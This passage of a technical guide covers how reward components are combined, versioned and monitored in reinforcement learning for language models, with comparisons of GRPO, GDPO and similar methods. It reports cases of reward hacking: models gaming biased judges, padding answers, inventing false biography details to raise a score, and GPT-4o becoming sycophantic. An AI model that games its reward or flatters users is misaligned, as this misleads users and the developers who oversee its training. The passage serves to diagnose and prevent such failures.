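| 0.5 | 52.1 (2.3) | 53.8 (0.8) | 56.5 (43.8) | 57.7 (32.1) |
| 0.25 | 53.3 (4.9) | 54.7 (3.9) | 56.8 (51.2) | 57.7 (32.8) |

Without the gate, halving the weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the length goal being much easier to meet than correctness. By the exchange rate for GRPO, a short answer at a weight of 0.5 earns more than a long one unless it is right over 50 percentage points less often, which is true of few questions. At 0.25, the gap has to exceed only 25 points for the long answer to earn more, and the share of long answers did start to rise.

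The gate had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, and the model gave more long answers. Only gated versions scored above the untrained model's 55.4%. Lowering the weight of a gated reward relaxed the limit steadily under GRPO. Under GDPO, most of the change came in the first step, from 1.0 to 0.75.

On the AIME, 4.6 points is less than a question and a half. Averages over all five mathematics tests are steadier. With a gate and a weight of 1, GRPO averaged 68.3% and GDPO 70.4%, but GRPO reached 70.6% when the weight was 0.25. A developer could therefore have matched GDPO's accuracy by tuning the weight. GDPO had a clearer advantage in length, with 4.9% of its answers over the limit, compared with 20.2% for the tuned GRPO.

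Results were similar on programming problems, where the rewards were the share of tests passed and a gated length bonus. Training with GDPO gave an average pass rate of 63.4% across four benchmarks, against 60.9% with GRPO, with almost the same number of long answers. When Liu, Dong and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly identical (62.0% and 61.9%), but GDPO led to fewer long answers (12.1% against 15.5%) and fewer programs with errors (12.8% against 14.2%).

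### Tests by other groups

Results from other groups are less uniform. The most favourable to GDPO come from Liu, Mao and colleagues, who trained four Qwen models as search agents with each algorithm. The rewards covered the answer, the number of queries and the summary of the results. GDPO's average accuracy over seven sets of questions was higher for all four models, by 1.9 to 4.2 points.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found almost no difference between GRPO and GDPO on programming. Their reward has seven components, including valid syntax, successful compilation, passing every test and speed, with weights from 0.05 for syntax to 0.60 for passing the tests. At three of four model sizes, the two methods' average scores over four benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points. On the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, GDPO led by 1.6 points.

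Hu, Jing and colleagues locate the problem in GRPO's denominator. The standard deviation of a total depends mostly on whichever components vary most. In their example, one large component accounts for 91% of the variance. Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the weighted total but changes the number it is divided by:

advantage = (total − mean total) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of components)

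The sum includes each component's correlation with itself, which is 1, and leaves out components that do not vary within the group. For the four correct answers that differ only in language, the denominator is 1 and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, so the bonus stays small. CorrGRPO scored 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO on the programming benchmarks.

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared methods for training a 4-billion-parameter model to reason about videos. The rewards covered format, accuracy on the task and length. They started every version from the same model and averaged the results over three seeds. The table averages their nine accuracy measures and the response lengths on four tests:

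| Method, with 16 rollouts per group | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 51.2 | 3,150 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.1 | 2,940 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy doubled | 54.2 | 3,141 |
| GRAB | 54.4 | 2,521 |

GDPO was slightly better than GRPO with equal weights, but doubling the weight on accuracy helped about three times as much. Finding that weight required a separate training run for each candidate.

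GRAB chooses new weights for every group. It finds the mixture of standardised components that varies least, then applies those weights to the original rewards. This puts less weight on components that duplicate each other and more on those that conflict. In the paper that proposed it, GRAB matched the tuned weights on accuracy with 20% fewer tokens. But it cannot help when a reward has only two components, because the mixture that varies least is then always half and half. It also stops the developer from setting priorities, and they may have good reasons to value accuracy over brevity.

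All three comparisons come from groups promoting their own methods, so each group had some reason to tune its own method more carefully. GDPO is a competing method in two of the comparisons and part of the proposed system in the search experiment.

### Objections that apply to any sum

GDPO still adds its components in the end, so *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes it as an implicit form of reward weighting, in which conflicting goals can still interfere with each other. Li, Guo and colleagues similarly object that when components disagree, fixed weights average them without resolving the disagreement.

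The objection is most serious for safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains agents to act as caregivers and treats safety as one of five components when it tests GDPO. An agent that scores 8 for reaching its goal but breaks a safety rule could end up with a higher advantage than one that scores 5 and stays safe. A large enough weight on safety would prevent this in most groups, but a gate that removes the other rewards after a violation would prevent it directly. The gate has the usual drawback that an agent that has not yet learned the rule would seldom receive the other rewards.

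Another proposal, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), adjusts the weights during training, shifting weight from components the model already satisfies to the rest. This addresses the problem of a model that keeps earning an easy reward without improving on the other components, but performance on a component could decline again once its weight is low.

### Components that rise and fall together

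Gates also complicate weighting. If format, length and structure all score 0 whenever the answer is wrong, all three partly measure correctness. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that adding them counts this shared part several times. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calls with gated rewards. When they normalised the components across the batch, the overlap between components accounted for 34% of the sum's variance with two rewards and 57% with four.

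Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants the weights to mean. Olaleye and colleagues note that a developer who only wants a weighted total of the raw rewards has nothing to correct, because adding the rewards before normalising them, as GRPO does, serves that purpose. A developer who awards bonuses only for correct answers probably does not mind that correctness counts for more.

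WAS-PO removes the overlap between components by transforming their advantages to be uncorrelated before adding them. It reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four components, by almost 4% on average. On new tasks, however, its accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's with three components and 0.03 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) with four. WAS-PO also normalises across the batch instead of within each group, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing the overlap.

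Removing the overlap can even turn a reward into a penalty. With two components of weights a and b, where a is the larger, the effective weight of the smaller one becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second component's effective weight becomes negative when the correlation between the two components exceeds 0.55. Olaleye and colleagues used these weights for correctness and format in a mathematics experiment, where the two scores had a correlation of about 0.98. The effective weights were 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, so a right answer earned a higher advantage without the required format than with it. The format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

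## Changing, versioning and monitoring a reward

Developers often change a reward during a project, and sometimes in the middle of a run. A reward version is the full set of code, weights, thresholds, judge models and prompts that produces the rewards at a given point in training. Without a record of each version, nobody can reproduce the run or tell whether reward rose because the model changed or because the scoring did.

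The record has to cover more than the formula:

| Item to record | Example of a change that alters the reward |
|---|---|
| Code and library versions | A mathematics checker gets new default settings |
| Answer parser | The parser starts reading answers outside the box |
| Reference answers and tests | Somebody corrects a wrong reference answer |
| Weights and gates | A language bonus goes from 0.1 to 0.2 |
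| Thresholds | A repetition check flags 20 repeated tokens instead of 50 |
| Judge model, its prompt and the rubric | The prompt tells the same judge to ignore length |
| System prompt | The instructions no longer mention the answer tag |
| Length cap | The limit goes from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens |
| Schedule | The length budget shrinks every 150 steps |

The advantage formula belongs in the record too, even though it doesn't produce the reward, because it determines how strongly each component affects the model.

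Prime Intellect, which publishes verifiers, an open library for building training tasks, lists adjusting the system prompt, refining the parser and adding reward functions among the common changes. Each creates a new reward version. Prime Intellect warns in its *Overview* that a future release will remove v0 of verifiers, so a developer who wants to repeat a run that used v0 should keep a copy.

### Separating a better model from a new scorer

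Suppose a developer fixes a parser between steps 500 and 600. The old parser missed some right answers, and the new one reads them. The developer has kept the rollouts from both steps and scores each set with both parsers:

| Rollouts from | Old parser | New parser |
|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Step 600 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The reward in the training log rises from 0.48 to 0.62, but only 0.02 of that rise comes from the model. The other 0.12 would have appeared even if the model had not changed. Rescoring works only if the developer stored the full text of the rollouts and can still run the old parser.

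A new judge can move the curve in the same way, and the model's name is not enough to identify a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against a deliberately biased judge while tracking a clean reward from another judge for comparison. Both judges used Qwen3.5-27B, so they would have looked identical in a log that recorded only the model.

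When the judge was biased towards certain wording or towards answers that praise themselves, its reward kept climbing after a certain step while the clean reward fell or levelled off. This happened on both sets of training data. A bias towards a certain tone had no such effect on one set, and a bias towards a certain format had none on the other. The paper suggests that the model rarely produced the favoured tone or format on those tasks, so it might have needed much longer to discover them. A biased judge can therefore look harmless in a short training run.

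### Logging each component

A single total can hide a component that is getting worse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write biographies with a three-component reward. During training, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The average of those two scores doubled, so the total looked healthy. The model had learned to fill biographies with exact dates, institutions and invented examples, many of them false.

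Training libraries make it easy to detect a reward component that has no effect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets up R1-Zero's reward as a list of two functions, one for accuracy and one for format. During training, TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of each function's scores and of the weighted total. A standard deviation of 0 means that a component has no effect on the advantages. TRL also logs the share of rollouts that hit the length limit and the average length of those that finished.

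The total reward is a weighted sum, so a function with a weight of 0 should add nothing to it while the function's average still appears in the log. A developer could use this to track the share of English words in Korean reasoning before deciding whether to add a language reward. Because the model does not train on this measurement, training does not directly reward gaming it.

The current version of verifiers keeps a more detailed record, called a trace, of each rollout. According to Prime Intellect, a trace lists rewards and other metrics separately, along with errors and the model and sampling settings used for each call. These settings could help explain a sudden change in scores.

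According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, developers using this library of training environments specify how the reward components combine. A gate sets the reward to 0 if a score falls below a threshold. A weighted sum requires weights that add up to 1. In the documentation's example, the share of tests a program passes has a weight of 0.7 and style has a weight of 0.3.

Under that rule, a developer who adds a component has to reduce the other weights. Suppose a model's programs pass half their tests and have perfect style, for a reward of 0.65. The developer adds a speed component with a weight of 0.2, and reduces the weight for tests from 0.7 to 0.56 and the weight for style from 0.3 to 0.24. If the programs are too slow to earn anything for speed, the reward drops to 0.52, even though the programs are the same. The separate averages for tests and style would not change.

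### DeepSeek's rewards from R1-Zero to V4

DeepSeek has published enough about its reasoning models to reconstruct a partial version history:

| Model and stage | Main reward components |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Accuracy and format, with equal weights |
| R1, first stage | The same kind of rules, plus language consistency |
| R1, second stage, first 1,300 steps | Rules for reasoning tasks, plus language consistency |
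| R1, second stage, last 400 steps | The same, plus learned models of helpfulness and safety for general tasks |
| V3.2 | Outcome, length and language for reasoning and agent tasks; rubric scores for general tasks |
| V4 | Separate rewards for each specialist model, with a different length penalty for each reasoning mode |

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because they are prone to reward hacking in long runs and take a lot of resources to retrain. It added the language component for R1 to make the reasoning easier to read, although this slightly reduced coding performance.

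R1's second stage used learned reward models for general tasks such as writing. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built the helpfulness model from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour length. It built the safety model from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

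The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scores both the reasoning and the summary. Switching the helpfulness model to the whole output would create a new version of the reward, even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

Despite these precautions, the helpfulness model caused the decline in programming-contest performance mentioned earlier. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. It reports no comparison with other durations, so 400 steps may not be the best choice. The trained model could also have become less safe or less helpful in ways a programming test cannot detect.

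For V3.2, DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent and general tasks in a single stage, because training on them in sequence can make a model forget earlier skills. A judge model scored the general tasks against a rubric written for each prompt. V3.2's published advantage formula subtracts the mean of the group's rewards but, unlike R1's, does not divide by their standard deviation, so it does not amplify small differences in language consistency when every answer is right. A record of only the reward components and their weights would not show this change.

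### V4's reasoning modes

DeepSeek-V4 has a mode that answers without extended reasoning and two reasoning modes, High and Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once). It also trained specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding.

DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, which trains a model to imitate others. The final model writes its own rollouts, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of the relevant specialist. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for V3.2, so a single length penalty no longer has to suit every mode. Developers still have to set priorities by choosing how much weight each specialist gets in the distillation.

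These are scores for the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, in percent:

| Test | No extended reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

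Max had a weaker length penalty than High. It scored about 11 points higher on Apex but only 1 to 4 points higher on most of the other tests in the table, and slightly lower on MCPAtlas. Max also had a context window three times as large in these tests and a system prompt that demanded exhaustive reasoning. As with V3.2 and Speciale, the effect of the penalty cannot be isolated from these scores.

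In V4's training, the model being trained also judges answers to tasks that rules cannot check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring robust and requires little human labelling. But if the judge uses the latest parameters, the reward version changes with every update, so a rising reward could mean better answers or more lenient scoring. Scoring a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals would help to distinguish the two, because any change in those scores must come from the judge.

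### Shrinking a length budget during training

Some developers plan changes to the reward in advance. Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, start with a generous length budget and reduce it in steps, so that the model can first find a method and then learn to express it briefly. The budget at step t is

B(t) = max(1, B₀ × γ^⌊t/T⌋)

B₀ is the starting budget, T is the number of steps between cuts, and γ is the fraction of the budget that remains after each cut. The brackets around t/T mean rounding down. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for correctness, format and length. The length score rises steadily to its maximum at the budget, then falls to 0 at twice the budget.

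In one schedule, the budget falls from 256 tokens to 87 in three cuts over 600 steps. If the maximum length score is 1, an answer of 200 tokens earns:

| Steps | Budget | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–149 | 256 | 0.78 |
| 150–299 | 179 | 0.88 |
| 300–449 | 125 | 0.40 |
| 450–600 | 87 | 0 |

If a model wrote the same answer throughout, its reward would rise and then collapse. The reward curve from such a run is hard to interpret unless the developer plots the budget and each reward component beside it.

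Hammoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's school-level problems and compared the shrinking budget with a fixed budget of 87 tokens. Both versions averaged just under 90 tokens per answer, down from 258 before training. Accuracy was 83.6% before training, 86.2% with the shrinking budget and 82.7% with the fixed one. GSM8K's test has 1,319 questions, so the gap between the two budgets is about 2.5 times its standard error if the scores are independent samples. The model trained with the shrinking budget also scored 7.3 and 4.8 points higher on two sets of altered word problems.

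In a similar comparison on MATH500, the shrinking budget reached 43.4% and the fixed one 38.8%. This is weaker evidence because the models appear to have been trained and tested on the same 500 problems.

The timing of the cuts mattered a great deal on harder problems. These versions all trained on GSM8K and went from 256 tokens to 87:

| Schedule | GSM8K: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: tokens | MATH500: accuracy (%) | MATH500: tokens | Five tests: accuracy (%) | Five tests: tokens |
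|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, halfway through | 86.8 | 178 | 9.8 | 336 | 52.4 | 248 |
| Three cuts by the same proportion | 86.2 | 89 | 37.4 | 201 | 57.9 | 135 |
| Seven cuts by the same proportion | 84.7 | 103 | 38.4 | 132 | 57.9 | 115 |
| About three cuts by the same number of tokens | 86.3 | 107 | 42.8 | 198 | 60.0 | 140 |

A single late cut did best on GSM8K but almost destroyed performance on MATH500. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that very late tightening harms long reasoning. The MATH500 result is so extreme that a fault in that one run could also explain it.

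It is also only indirect evidence about delayed length penalties, because this model had a length reward from the first step. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Kimi's penalty, which began only after ordinary training, caused little or no loss of accuracy. Changing the target abruptly may do more harm than introducing the penalty late.

The shape of the length score also mattered. When any answer within the budget earned the full length score, average length fell from 135 tokens to 94 and average accuracy from 57.9% to 55.0%. Changing the weights had less effect on GSM8K. Moving from 0.6 for correctness and 0.3 for length to 0.3 and 0.6 lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 85.4% and length from 93.5 tokens per answer to 92.3.

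### Raising a length limit

Other schedules raise the length limit during training. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Performance and response length both jumped then, which DeepSeek attributes to the new limit. Rollouts cut off at the limit usually score as wrong, so the limit was effectively part of the reward.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a more gradual increase in the output limit, from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five steps. MiniMax raised the limit when the longest 1% of outputs approached it and a measure of the text's predictability had stabilized. The 80,000-token version scored 86.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 83.3% for the 40,000-token version, and 65.0% on programming problems, compared with 62.3%. It scored lower on retail customer-service tasks, at 63.5% compared with 67.8%.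 MiniMax also switched to harder problems for the extended training, so the higher limit may not explain all of these differences.

Each increase in the length limit caused the ends of long outputs to become garbled late in that stage. MiniMax found that wrong answers were lengthening faster than right ones and reaching the limit first, so the last part of the permitted length contained mostly wrong answers, and large negative updates built up there. In response, MiniMax stopped repetitive rollouts early, changed how it averaged the loss and limited the size of updates.

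Rewarding length directly requires similar caution. *Chart-RVR* (2025), a method for training models to explain their answers about charts, included a reward for longer reasoning, and some models filled the space with blank lines or repetition. The revised reward gives 0.5 for at least 100 tokens and 1 only above a higher threshold, so the model has an easier first target. More than five line breaks in a row reduce the length reward to 0. According to the paper, a model may never recover once training collapses in this way. If it doesn't, the developer has to both correct the reward and return to a copy of the model saved before the collapse.

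### Monitoring a judge for length bias

MiniMax used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, then gradually mixed in general tasks scored by a judge model. The judge gave longer answers higher scores even when a shorter one was better. Before training, MiniMax tried to correct this with more varied examples, deliberately misleading examples and changes to the judge's design, but the judge's scores often still pushed the model towards longer answers during training.

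MiniMax monitored the judge's bias toward longer outputs throughout the run. It checked for outputs that grew longer and earned more reward from the judge without improving task success or the depth of the reasoning. When they appeared, MiniMax recalibrated the judge immediately. It also limited the influence of extreme reward values.

Suppose average response length rises by 40% in 200 steps and the judge's score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, while the share of tasks solved stays at 55%. The unchanged solve rate makes it more likely that the judge is biased toward longer responses, though the increases in length and score could also mean that the model has learned to reason more thoroughly. After the judge is recalibrated, the score might return to 0.60, and a developer without a record of the change could mistake the correction for a loss of ability.

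*MiniMax-M1* does not give the thresholds or the number of recalibrations, and has no comparison run without monitoring. It is good evidence that checking a judge only before training can fail, but it does not measure how well the live monitoring worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A new component can also reduce the influence of one that was preventing a problem. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery and replies that reinforced users' doubts, anger or impulsive plans.

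The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

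The primary signal can lose influence even if its scoring doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, both replies average 0.75, so training no longer favours the frank one. These figures are invented, because OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the combined model did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it partly measured whether people liked the replies, which the new signal also rewarded.

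By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when other measurements look good. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the feedback signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

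### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI later traced a smaller habit to a specific reward. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the model, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

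To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This kind of comparison requires a separate score for each reward component, because a total would not show which component raised the score.

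The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred between the two settings. It says the habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5.

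OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the habit. The evidence for the reward's role is strong but not experimental, because OpenAI did not report a matching run without the reward. If developers label reused outputs with the reward version that produced them, they can find and remove the affected examples before training the next model.
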